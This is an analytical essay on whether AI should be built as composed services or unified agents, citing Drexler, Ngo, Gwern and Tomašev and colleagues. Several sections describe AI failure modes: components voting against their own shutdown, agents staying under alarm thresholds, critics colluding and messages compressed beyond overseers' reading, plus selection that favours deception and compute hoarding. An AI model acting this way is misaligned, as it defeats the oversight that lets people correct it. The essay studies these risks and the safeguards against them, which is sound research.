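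Fixed rules caught some of what the agents missed. A sealed-bid auction that always chose the highest authorized bid defeated agents' attempts at deception, and in another task a program compared two sets of results and rejected them when they differed. Tomašev and colleagues propose similar safeguards for markets of agents, including permanent records of activity, reputation systems and contracts that check results automatically. These safeguards would do some of an orchestrator's checking without giving any agent the orchestrator's powers.

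A market is harder to supervise than an orchestrator. If the financial report turns out to be wrong, the orchestrator's log can show each agent's instructions and output. In a market, that record may be split among several owners, each of whom saw only one transaction. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands" and warn that central oversight of a large network may not be possible. Automatic contracts help only when someone can specify a good result in advance. A program can check that the revenue figure matches the filing, but it would be hard to write one that judges whether the report gives the right advice.

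## Whether the whole system acts as one agent

Removing the orchestrator takes away the most obvious place for a dangerous goal, but the components might still pursue a goal together. According to Drexler, people discussing AI safety widely assumed that they would, treating any group of rational AI agents as a single, larger agent. He calls the case for doing so "extraordinarily weak".

### Rational parts without a shared goal

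Drexler's argument starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent's choices are consistent in certain ways, the agent behaves as if it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest expected utility. One requirement is transitivity, which means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

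These requirements can be easy to meet. A system meets them if it never acts, acts only once, or is indifferent between all outcomes. A translator can also meet them, however much it knows about the world. Having a utility function therefore does not indicate that a component is dangerous.

A system can fail to meet the requirements even when each of its components meets them. Drexler notes that there is no standard way to combine the utilities of different agents. A voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785 illustrates the problem. Suppose three components manage a plant with a worn pump. They decide by majority vote whether to repair the pump now (A), run it at reduced pressure (B) or run it at full pressure (C).

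| Component | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production scheduler | C, full pressure | A, repair | B, reduced pressure |
| Safety monitor | A, repair | B, reduced pressure | C, full pressure |
| Cost controller | B, reduced pressure | C, full pressure | A, repair |

Each component's ranking is transitive, but the majority's is not. A beats B with the votes of the scheduler and the monitor. B beats C with those of the monitor and the cost controller, and C beats A with those of the scheduler and the cost controller. A utility function for the whole system would have to satisfy

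u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)

which is impossible. If each change of plan costs $1,000, too little to alter any ranking, the system will pay to switch from A to C, from C to B, and from B back to A. It ends where it began, $3,000 poorer.

This proves only that a system of rational components need not maximize a utility function. Its developers could instead have each component score the options and add up the scores, and the system would then maximize the total. Whether the system maximizes a utility function therefore depends on the rule for combining the components' decisions, and rational components can be combined under different rules.

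Drexler also argues that a group gives its users options that a single agent does not. A user can ask one component for a plan and a rival component to criticize it. Modeling the two as one agent assumes that the user can't consult them separately.

### Steering without a utility function

Suppose there is a fourth option, D, in which the plant's staff switch the system off. If the developers scored the components on output, safety or costs in a way that gives no credit while the system is off, each component ranks D last. The cycle among A, B and C remains, so the system still has no utility function. But its components vote three to nothing against D, whatever the pump is doing. The system will therefore always choose to stay on, even though nobody gave it that goal.

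Disagreement among components gives no protection against an outcome they all favour. In this example the remedy is simple, because the developers can exclude the off switch from the vote. A remedy is harder to find when nobody knows what a few hundred components will agree on.

Bostrom listed five aims that agents with long-term goals tend to share: preserving themselves, keeping their goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving their technology and acquiring resources. Drexler expects a large system of AI services to tend towards all five without planning to. For example, people keep software that provides a valuable service, and competition improves hardware. He calls such tendencies tropisms, the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light. He points out that the global economy already has these tendencies, and argues that crediting it with a "will" would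 be like crediting an ecosystem with one.

The distinction affects what people can do about a harmful tendency. Farmers can drain an aquifer even though none of them wants it empty, and a charge for water may be enough to stop them. An agent that wanted the aquifer empty would look for a way around the charge. A tropism can still do great damage before anyone changes the incentives, and the people who benefit from it may resist the change.

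Researchers can test how far a group of agents behaves as a unit. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a game in which each proposed a whole number and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, did not know how many others were playing, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten raised their guesses after hearing "too low", the total overshot, so they needed to respond in different ways.

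One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here V is the group's total error, Xₖ is agent k's guess relative to an equal share of the target, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A positive S means the group's current error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Riedl combined this with other tests because agents that duplicate one another can make S negative even when the group is coordinated.

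Groups with plain instructions showed little coordination between agents. Giving each agent a different personality produced stable differences in how they played. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, their differences became complementary and served the group's aim. The main experiment used GPT-4.1, an older model. Because Riedl supplied the aim, the experiment does not show that a group will develop its own goal. Still, a small change in instructions can turn the same components from a loose collection into something more like a team, and safety tests on the components alone would not detect the change.

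### How agency could return

A system that keeps reversing its decisions is of little use, so its developers will try to make it consistent. At the plant, they might add a rule that a decision stands until all three components vote to change it. If a repair is under way when the rule takes effect, it continues even though two of the three components would rather run the pump at full pressure. The system then has a stable policy that most of its components oppose.

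Budgets, charters and chains of command similarly keep a firm on one course while its employees disagree, join and leave. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call such organizations group agents, and the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) draws on their work to suggest that a fully automated corporation could have motives distinct from those of its members. Employees of a human firm can refuse an order, resign or call the police. An automated firm might lack this safeguard, because a component that only converts documents will convert whatever it receives.

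Competition could also produce goal-directed systems that nobody designed. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that selecting AI systems for beating their rivals may favour traits such as aggression and deception. Even a small advantage can spread. Suppose 1% of the systems on a market hoard computing power, and this helps them win customers, so that their number grows by 10% in each round of copying while the number of other systems grows by 5%. After n rounds, the ratio of hoarders to the rest is

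(1/99) × (1.10/1.05)ⁿ

The hoarders make up half the market after about 99 rounds and 99% of it after about 198. If a round takes a week, they reach 99% in less than four years.

Selection does not always favour bad behaviour. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a game that tempted them to be selfish, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Populations of Claude agents cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were often below 60%. These models are now old, but the differences suggest that cooperation depends on the components' initial dispositions as well as on competition.

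An owner can also give the system an open-ended goal. In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo imagines a company where one AI gives strategic advice and another carries it out. Once the chief executive can no longer improve on the work of either, the company has no reason to keep the executive. It joins the narrow systems into one that makes decisions and acts on them, and may tell it to "maximise shareholder value", a task that, unlike repairing a pump, is never finished.

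Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats. In his own report, Drexler calls systems built to maximize money a particularly difficult problem. People would be assembling such an agent on purpose, so it would not have to emerge unexpectedly, and the argument about utility functions offers no protection against it. How likely this is depends largely on how much a company gains by removing people from its decisions.

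Drexler also concedes that some configurations of stable components could behave in harmful and unexpected ways, and that there is "no bright line between safe CAI services and unsafe AGI agents". He expects unintended interactions between services to be routine, which would give researchers experience in avoiding them, and he thinks avoiding them is easier than confining a hostile superintelligence.

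His optimism is reasonable if small failures resemble the large ones that might follow. They may not, because according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a small change, such as introducing a new agent, can abruptly shift the behaviour of a whole system. Years of experience with the system might then be a poor guide to what it does after the change.

### Patchwork AGI

In the patchwork AGI hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues, a network of AI agents becomes generally intelligent without anyone intending it. Companies build agents for different jobs, and the software around each agent makes it better at its own job and sometimes worse at others. Shared communication standards then let the agents find and use one another's skills.

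General intelligence could appear gradually, as the network accumulates skills, or suddenly, if someone introduces a much better orchestrator. The timing also depends on how easily businesses can adopt agents. As long as connecting an agent to other systems is expensive, the network stays sparse. If standards make it almost free, Tomašev and colleagues think the network could become complex faster than people can build safeguards for it.

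People might not notice when the network crossed the threshold. A developer who trains a single powerful model can test it before release, but no one is responsible for testing a network with hundreds of owners.

Some of the network's parts may be people. A person might sign a contract, vouch for a business partner or install a machine, supplying the legal standing, trust or physical presence that the software lacks. That person may see only one step and know nothing of the larger project, so including people in a system does not guarantee human oversight of the whole plan.

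The hypothesis rests partly on the limits of individual models, which have changed since Tomašev and colleagues wrote in 2025. They reported that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete half the time. In November 2026, the evaluator METR found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. Genewein and colleagues list other achievements from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks.

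Progress of this kind makes networks more capable, but it also weakens the case that a patchwork will come first, because a network adds less as single models get closer to general intelligence. However, Genewein and colleagues report broad agreement that current methods are insufficient for human-level AGI, partly because models cannot keep learning from experience as people do. A patchwork could therefore still come first, though its members would probably be much broader than the narrow specialists in Drexler's report.

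Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of safeguards, on the principle that one layer may catch what another misses.

| Layer | Aim | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Limit what agents can do to one another and to the outside world | Monitored connections to the internet; automatic halts when activity surges; deposits that agents lose if they cause harm |
| Baseline agent safety | Admit only agents that meet minimum standards | Resistance to malicious prompts; a reliable way to stop an agent |
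| Monitoring and oversight | Detect new kinds of failure as they happen | Searches for clusters of agents that may be forming an "intelligence core"; independent human overseers |
| Regulation | Provide outside authority and accountability | Liability for groups of agents; insurance; taxes on excessive accumulation of computing power |

Several of the measures address problems specific to networks of agents. Stopping one agent may achieve little if it has already delegated the job, so overseers need a record of every task it has passed on. Agents might learn to keep their activity just below a known alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep some thresholds secret and change them over time. They would also block agents that run code from directly calling agents that hold data, and route those requests through a monitored gateway.

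They acknowledge that many of these measures do not yet exist in a usable form. Shared base models could weaken several layers at once, and a powerful company or the patchwork itself could take over the central safety bodies. The market rules have a more basic weakness because they work inside a controlled, designed market, whereas the hypothesis is most worrying for networks that grow on the open internet without a designer.

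### Collectives of general agents

In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo considers a different kind of system, whose members are each generally intelligent, may start as identical copies, and might have large-scale goals of their own. He compares them with humans. No single person was clever enough to take over the world from chimpanzees, but millions of people could do it by sharing and accumulating knowledge.

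He thinks such a collective would probably be less goal-directed than a single AGI that could do the same amount of intellectual work, because its members may pursue different goals. But competition among members could push the group towards dangerous behaviour, just as competition between companies makes people more dangerous to chimpanzees. A collective may also be harder to correct. Developers can retrain a single system on a new objective, but with a group they first have to work out which members caused a good or bad result.

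Ngo hopes a collective would be easier to understand, since its members need a common language, and suggests limiting how much data they can exchange. A commenter objected that agents under such a limit would compress their messages until they looked like noise to anyone without the key. If so, the limit would make the messages harder to read unless developers also required a format people could follow.

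Genewein and colleagues also begin with agents that are already AGI, and ask how a group of them could become superintelligent, informally meaning more capable than large organizations of people. They argue that such groups could be more centralized than human ones, because an AGI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. They also think a need to coordinate specialists could easily lead to group agency.

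Both works assume that the members are generally intelligent, so neither shows that narrow components can form a general agent. They are still relevant to systems in which copies of one broad model take different roles. Genewein and colleagues call much of this specialization superficial and attribute the gains mostly to parallel work.

### Failures that appear only in the system

A system can cause harm that none of its components would cause alone, even if the system has no goal. Wang (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, found that models that almost never behaved unsafely on their own behaved unsafely as parts of a system. In simulations, five such models assigned to combine other agents' reports repeated a corrupted agent's error in 751 of 757 trials. When a strong orchestrator relied on a weaker sub-agent, the system was about as safe as the weaker model.

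The stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows how fast such failures can spread. US shares lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading volume rose to almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. None of these programs was designed to produce a crash, so testing each one for harmful goals would not have prevented it.

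Hyland and colleagues concede that a system of bounded agents may be harder to predict than a single model, but argue that it can still be easier to govern, because overseers can read the messages between agents more easily than the internal activity of a large network. This argument holds only if developers confine the agents to channels that people can monitor. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) propose studying the points at which one agent's output becomes another's input. Researchers would vary the rules at those points in simulated populations and look for the thresholds at which harmful collective behaviour begins. The method could find failures before deployment, provided the simulated agents behave like the real ones.

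### Collusion between components

Many safety measures for composed systems rely on one component to check another, so they fail if the components collude. Drexler argues that developers can readily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar agents that deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do. It becomes much harder when there are many dissimilar agents, when each makes a single decision that few others observe, and when any one critic can expose a deception. He thinks developers have good reasons to build systems this way anyway, since varied proposals and independent critics also improve answers.

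If each of five critics has a 60% chance of noticing a deceptive plan and they judge independently, the plan gets past all of them about 1% of the time (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01). If they are copies that always reach the same verdict, it gets past them 40% of the time. Drexler's conditions are achievable, but a system of agents that share a base model, keep memories and work together for months meets few of them.

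Agents may be able to collude without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues cite economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by observing the market. A monitor that read every message would miss this, so they propose looking for suspicious correlations in the agents' actions. Such correlations are hard to interpret when the agents share a base model, because the agents would often act alike without colluding.

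## Whether composed systems can compete with unified agents

Companies will probably build unified agents if they do the same work better or more cheaply, however safe composed systems are. Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* presents this as one side of a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe and weak ones are hard to combine into a competitive system.

Let s be the greatest power a service can have while its developers can still keep it safe, and let c be the least power each service needs if the whole collection is to compete. Composition can be both safe and competitive only if

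c ≤ s

Ngo's dilemma doesn't prove that this condition fails, because some intermediate level of power might meet both requirements. Developers can also move both limits, raising s by cutting a powerful model off from the internet and lowering c by splitting tasks better. Progress in unified agents raises c, because the composed system then has to compete with stronger agents.

### Why one system might be more efficient

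In 2019, Ngo expected c to be high partly because he doubted that people could specify parts as good as the ones a unified system learns. Language models have since made the problem easier because components can exchange ordinary sentences. An engineer can connect a translation component to a code-writing one without designing a format for every fact they might exchange. People can also read these messages. However, each handoff still loses some information.

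Ngo also points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. A service that plans pump maintenance and one that reviews contracts both have to read, do arithmetic and work out what a client wants. If hundreds of services need these faculties, he expects that merging the services into one system would be more efficient.

Drexler would give the services a shared component instead. A driving system trained only on roads may rarely encounter a child chasing a ball, which is common in playgrounds. It would do better with a model of human behaviour trained on many settings. Services can therefore share abilities without forming a single agent, but the shared component has to become broader as more services rely on it. In many current systems, that component is a large general model.

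Ngo thinks an AI that could pick up new tasks without long retraining, as people can, would also be more efficient than a set of services that developers had to keep retraining. He adds that such an AI would look like the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about, and no longer like a service.

Drexler's figures for pooled learning partly address whether composed systems can compete with unified agents. If N copies of a system share what they learn, they gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and each copy bears 1/N of the training cost. If 100,000 plants use the same pump controller, retraining it for $1 million costs $10 per copy. But a plant with a request that no other plant shares would have to pay the full million.

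Language models reduce the need to choose between fast learning and fixed components. A model with fixed weights can often learn an unusual task from a few examples in its prompt. This provides some of the speed Ngo wanted within the limits Drexler wanted, as long as the material fits in the model's context.

### Why tools might lose to agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern expects agents to outcompete tool AIs, arguing that acting makes an AI both more useful and more intelligent.

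The argument about usefulness relies on Amdahl's law. If people's steps take up a fraction h of the time a process needs, then speeding up everything else can make the process at most

1/h

times as fast. Gwern's example is a trading algorithm with a human overseer who causes half the delay. However good the algorithm becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. The better the AI, the more a company gains by removing the person, and it may accept an AI that is worse in other ways to get that speed.

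Gwern finds a precedent in "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of computers. At first, grandmasters chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that several programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the same change elsewhere, but expects the pressure for it to persist.

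This argument counts against requiring a person's approval at every step, but not against dividing work among components, since Drexler lets some services act without waiting for a person. However, a composed system faces its own version of Amdahl's law. If messages and checks between components take up a fifth of the time, faster components can never make the system more than five times as fast.

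Gwern argues that learning and reasoning involve choices, such as which examples to study, how long to spend on a hard problem, which database to search and which experiment to run. Making these choices is a form of action, and an AI that learns to make them well can get better answers from less data or computation.

Suppose the pump engineer wants to find the pressure at which a seal starts to leak, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random pressures would take roughly a thousand trials. If the engineer chooses each pressure based on the last result, about ten trials are enough, because each one halves the remaining range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern cites a general result that, for simple problems like this, a learner that chooses its own data needs a number of examples proportional to log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε to reach an error of ε.

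Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, which beat the world's top Go players. It first learned to predict moves from a fixed collection of human games, which brought it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, because it could explore positions that had not appeared in any human game. Gwern acknowledges that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

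### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can turn itself into a tool by doing nothing except communicating, so it has every strategy a tool has and others besides. If T is the set of strategies open to a tool, A is the set open to an agent, and V(π) is how well a strategy π performs, then

max V(π) over A ≥ max V(π) over T

The inequality is correct, but it compares the best possible strategies, not the ones training will find. Gwern therefore adds two assumptions. The agent must have enough data to learn when it should not act, and it must plan far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Either assumption can fail. If one bad experiment destroys the pump, the agent may never get enough experience to learn which experiments to avoid. V may also leave out costs that matter to a buyer. A plant's insurer might prefer a tool because it has fewer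 strategies and so fewer ways to cause an accident.

Similar reasoning can favour composition. A collection of services could include a unified agent and pass every job to it, so the best collection must be at least as good as the best unified agent. Drexler likewise writes that an AGI agent cannot offer services beyond the scope of comprehensive ones. Both arguments are true almost by definition, and neither shows which design costs less or is easier to train.

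The actions that improve learning are also mostly bounded. Choosing the next pressure to test doesn't require a long-term goal. A service could run a hundred tests, report the result and stop. Gwern's argument is therefore a serious problem for Karnofsky's tool AI, which took no actions, but a much smaller one for Drexler's services.

Another reply to Gwern accepts that agents are useful but denies that they are the main source of AI's abilities. Predicting text from a huge fixed dataset is a very efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. For GPT-3.5, a language model behind the first version of ChatGPT, this prediction training used almost all the training computation, and much less was needed to then turn the predictor into a chatbot. On this view, most of the system's ability comes from the large static model, and the agent is a small addition to it.

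A stage's share of the computation is a poor measure of its importance, though. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro far outscored its predecessor at hacking, although both have the same base model. The reply supports separating intelligence from agency, but not building intelligence out of narrow components, because a large model trained to predict every kind of text is very broad.

### What buyers need

Drexler's report has a section titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", in which he argues that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and for how reliably and cheaply it does it. None of these services requires every ability. Meeting all demands requires a way to develop new services, but a composed system would include one, so a unified agent would offer buyers nothing they could not already get.

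Drexler thought critics expected separate systems to be expensive to develop because they imagined a universal system and asked how to divide it. Developers usually start with components instead. To build a self-driving car that talks to its passengers, they combine components for vision, planning, speech recognition and language, some of which already exist. They can use tested components in many products and replace a component when a competitor makes a better one.

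Drexler's argument shows that buyers need not want a unified agent for its own sake. It doesn't show that services would be cheaper, because it assumes that other services can coordinate them and present them to the user as a seamless whole. Drexler and Ngo disagree about how much that would cost.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that composed systems can compete on price. They say a leading model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. They think specialized models might still cost slightly less even if leading models became much cheaper. But that saving may not cover the cost of finding, testing and connecting each specialized model.

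Tomašev and colleagues also appeal to an old argument for markets, that knowledge of what people need is scattered among many buyers and sellers. They argue that a decentralized economy of agents would discover and meet those needs far more efficiently than any centralized model. But scattered knowledge is a stronger argument for many applications than for many models, because a company that sells one general model can let each customer supply the local details. They also concede that centralized AI systems may avoid some of the inefficiencies of centralized human organizations.

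### The price of a specialist

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) makes a more detailed economic case. It defines a small model as one that can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Serving a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. Most calls that AI agents make to language models are narrow and repetitive, such as extracting data from a document or writing a command in a fixed format, so using a large model for them means paying for abilities the task doesn't need.

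The paper proposes a way to replace the large model gradually. Developers record the calls their agent makes, remove private data and group similar calls. They then choose a small model for each frequent task and fine-tune it, typically on 10,000 to 100,000 examples. Fine-tuning takes only a few hours on one graphics processor, or less on several. Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining narrow systems, whereas in this proposal a broad system comes first and its records provide the training data for narrow ones.

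Whether using a specialist instead of a large model saves money depends on the number of requests and the specialist's error rate. Suppose 1,000 requests cost $20 with the large model and $1 with the specialist, and preparing the specialist costs $2,000. The specialist pays for itself after about 105,000 requests. But if it makes 20 more errors per 1,000 requests and each costs $1 to fix, the large model is cheaper at any volume.

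*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* discusses two main objections, one of which is that a larger model of the same generation understands language better and will therefore do better even on narrow tasks. The paper replies that developers can fine-tune the small model and let it reason for longer, and that an agent has usually already broken the job into simple steps. The last point holds only for jobs that split well into such steps.

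The other objection concerns economies of scale. Thousands of customers can keep a general model's servers busy, while a specialist's servers may often stand idle. According to the paper, this question is unresolved and the answer varies from case to case. If a specialist is 20 times cheaper at full load and the large model's servers are busy 60% of the time, the specialist remains cheaper as long as its own servers are busy more than 3% of the time. Salaries for the people who maintain dozens of separate models could easily matter more than server costs.

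The paper recommends mixed systems, with small models by default and large ones for open-ended conversation and general reasoning, but it acknowledges that developers of new agents kept choosing large general models. It attributes this partly to the $57 billion already invested in central computing infrastructure, benchmarks that reward breadth, and a lack of publicity for small models. Those may be real obstacles, but a simpler possible explanation is that one general model is more convenient and makes fewer mistakes.

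### A mathematical case for composition

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, try to prove that systems of specialized agents learn exponentially more efficiently than a single model. They first argue that a single model has to compromise between tasks. If the best settings for translation differ from the best settings for chess, a model trained on both ends up with settings somewhere in between and does worse at each than a specialist would.

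The second argument concerns the amount of data. The difficulty of learning a task depends on its dimension, roughly the number of independent quantities that affect the answer. Let D be the dimension of all the tasks together, d the dimension of the hardest single task, K the number of specialists and N the number of training examples. Ignoring constants, the errors are approximately

unified: N^(−1/D)

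composed: K · N^(−1/d)

With D = 20, d = 4, K = 5 and 100 million examples, the unified model's error is about 0.40 and the composed system's is 0.05. The gap widens as the data grows.

The result depends heavily on what Liao and colleagues assume about the unified model. They assume that each real task is confined to a small region of a much larger space, and that specialists can use this structure while the unified model must learn the entire space. A large network that learned to recognize which task it was given could avoid much of this disadvantage, and the exponential gap would no longer follow.

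The argument about compromise has a similar weakness, because it assumes that each task has an isolated best setting of the model's parameters and that these settings differ. But a large enough network may have many equally good settings for each task, including some that suit all of them. The proof also leaves little room for one task to help with another, although such help is a large part of the case for general models.

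Liao and colleagues also assume that the tasks are perfectly separated and, for the main result, that the router almost never chooses the wrong specialist. They relax the second assumption and conclude that there is a best number of agents, because too few cannot specialize and too many are hard to route between. In their formula, however, both sources of error grow with the number of agents. The best number would be above one only if dividing the work more finely also made each specialist's task simpler, an effect the formula does not include.

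The proof therefore shows that specialists outperform a unified agent when the tasks separate cleanly, the router is nearly perfect and the unified agent cannot learn the same separation. It doesn't show that these conditions hold for real work. Liao and colleagues cite the success of mixture-of-experts networks as support, but people did not design the specialists inside those networks. Liao and colleagues also dismiss most current multi-agent frameworks as fixed pipelines built on human assumptions, a criticism similar to Ngo's.

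### What routing saves

Lee (2026) compares costs in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, each answered 294 questions in English, Korean and Hindi. The questions covered seven types of task, including mathematics, coding, extracting data and using software tools. Lee ran the whole test twice and counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

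Using a fixed table to assign a model to each kind of question in advance produced 262 correct answers for $3.33, compared with 245 for $7.69 from the best single model.

The saving is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Lee chose the table using the same 294 questions he scored it on, with only 14 for each combination of task and language, so some of the choices in it probably reflect luck. Between two identical runs, 5.4% of the individual results changed, while the total bill changed by less than 4%. The questions also came sorted by type, whereas a deployed system would have to identify the type itself.

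Routers that learn to choose a model for each question have done less well than their designers hoped. Lee describes a comparison of 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, in which very different designs scored nearly the same and the best fell 10 to 30 percentage points short of a perfect router. Lee also reports that *LLMRouterBench* (2026), which covered 33 models, found that several recent routers, including commercial ones, did not reliably beat the best single model.

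Savings also vary with the task. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects results from earlier systems, including RouteLLM, which sends easier questions to a cheaper model. On a conversation test, RouteLLM kept about 95% of GPT-4's score while cutting costs by a factor of about 3.7. At the same setting, it kept only about 87% on school mathematics problems and saved less.

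Lee's test used only general models. The result shows that combining general models with different prices and strengths can be worthwhile. It provides little evidence about narrow specialists, or about long jobs in which one wrong choice affects everything that follows.

### Protein design as a test case

Protein design was a clear success for specialized AI. RFdiffusion, one of the leading systems, only generates new protein shapes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* showed that general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences by reasoning and writing code.

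In the first experiment described in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five target proteins. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates for the laboratory. Of the 322 designs tested, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target. The original RFdiffusion paper reported 19%, though the two figures come from separate experiments.

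In the second experiment, the models rewrote parts of existing antibodies and related proteins, an easier task because these proteins already worked. Of 182 redesigned sequences for small antibodies called nanobodies, 128 attached to their targets. So did 179 of 272 redesigned fragments of therapeutic antibodies.

On MotifBench, a computational test of designing proteins around a required structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. An unreleased OpenAI model met the criteria with 43.7% of its designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

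A general model can therefore match or beat a specialist in a field that seemed to need one. But the first laboratory experiment used a composed system, in which a general model proposed shapes and specialists did the rest. The published results do not show how well GPT-6.2 would have done without the specialists. The experiment also does not show narrow parts adding up to a general ability, because the general model made the central design decisions.

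OpenAI still sells specialized models. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* describes a life-sciences model that combines GPT-5.5's coding and tool use with greater skill in medicinal chemistry and genomics. It became available to eligible organizations worldwide in September 2026. heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind* reports that the first version could use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources, and that it beat the general GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks in a test of laboratory research skills. That advantage is modest, and GPT-Rosalind is a specialized version of a general model, not a narrow system built from scratch.

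### Predictions and results since 2019

Drexler was wrong about how useful a single broad system would be. In 2019 he asked why anyone would expect "a compelling advantage" from training one undifferentiated system on radically different tasks. At the time, researchers were struggling to transfer skills even between similar video games. Language models later gained that advantage, largely by predicting text. Drexler did not consider that method in this argument, which was about reinforcement learning.

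Drexler was right that capable systems would use distinct components. General models now call search engines, code interpreters and specialist models, and developers assign them separate roles. But he expected a system's breadth to come from the collection of components, whereas current systems usually have a general model at the centre with narrower tools around it.

Ngo was right that tasks would share enough underlying abilities to make a broad system efficient, and that learned structure would outperform much of what people designed. He was less accurate about the source of that breadth. He noted that many researchers expected superhuman AGI to emerge from agents trained in simulated worlds, and argued that such agents would not be bounded even if people used them as services. Much of the breadth came instead from training on text, which produced models that developers can run one request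 at a time.

Ngo also suggested a reason services might replace most workers before any superhuman AGI existed. Deep learning might keep succeeding wherever there was plenty of data, but not produce general reasoning. An AI could then imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them without understanding the law as they do. Models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code make this explanation less plausible, although services could still come first for other reasons.

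Gwern correctly expected strong demand for AIs that act. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* cites surveys in which more than half of large IT enterprises were using AI agents by 2025. But he underestimated how much a model could learn without acting. He wrote that more data probably would not help a tool AI much, since it would mostly repeat what the AI already had. More text, along with larger models, helped a great deal. Gwern later remarked on how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text.

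Tomašev and colleagues more recently predicted that businesses would combine models of different prices, and Lee's results support this prediction. No one has yet tested their stronger claim that a decentralized economy of agents would outperform any centralized model.

People may not choose between composed systems and unified agents on cost and quality alone. Drexler himself thought people would probably build AGI unless someone actively prevented it, because so many dreamed of doing so. Ngo expected researchers to favour a single goal-directed agent even if another approach were equally good, because people naturally think in terms of individuals with goals. If they are right, composed systems would need more than equal performance to displace unified agents.

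## How modular design speeds or slows recursive improvement

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, so a design that improves faster could overtake one that starts ahead. Comparing costs today therefore may not show which design will lead later.

### Two loops

The older picture of recursive improvement goes back to Good, who thought that a machine that could design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Later writers often imagined a single agent that rewrites its own program. That agent does the research, receives the improvement, and uses the added ability to pursue its goals.

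Drexler describes a process he calls R&D automation, in which a collection of AI services improves without any service altering itself. Some services look for better algorithms and training methods, others build systems from them, and others test the results. Suppose one service finds a way to halve the cost of training code-writing systems. A second service uses the method to train a better code writer, and a third tests it. The developers then use the new code writer throughout their research, including in the service that found the method. Drexler compares this to the community of human AI researchers, whose loosely connected projects improve one another's tools.

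He also argues that developers would reach this loop first. Before an AI could rewrite itself into something dangerous, it would have to be good at AI development, and in the usual takeover stories it gains that skill before the skills needed to model the world and seize control. Developers could then use the system as a research tool, and he sees no practical reason for them to build the whole process into an agent. The argument is weaker for language models, which learn about programming, persuasion and strategy from the same text, so the period in which a system is good at AI research but otherwise harmless may be short or may never occur.

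Mathematical models of recursive improvement mostly fit either loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research system instead of an isolated agent. Its main quantities are how much each gain in ability raises research productivity, how long that takes, and how quickly further gains become harder to find. Modular design can speed or slow improvement by changing any of these.

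### The argument for complete automation

Drexler argues in three steps that AI could automate all of AI research:

1. Advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Therefore, advances in AI will make it possible to automate and speed up all of AI research.

Drexler presents the first step as a hypothesis. It is a reasonable premise for readers who already expect AI to match people at everything, but it cannot persuade those who doubt that limited services can cover every task. It also leaves open how soon AI will be able to do each task. Drexler expected that fundamental innovations would depend on human insight for some time, as would choosing what automated searches should look through.

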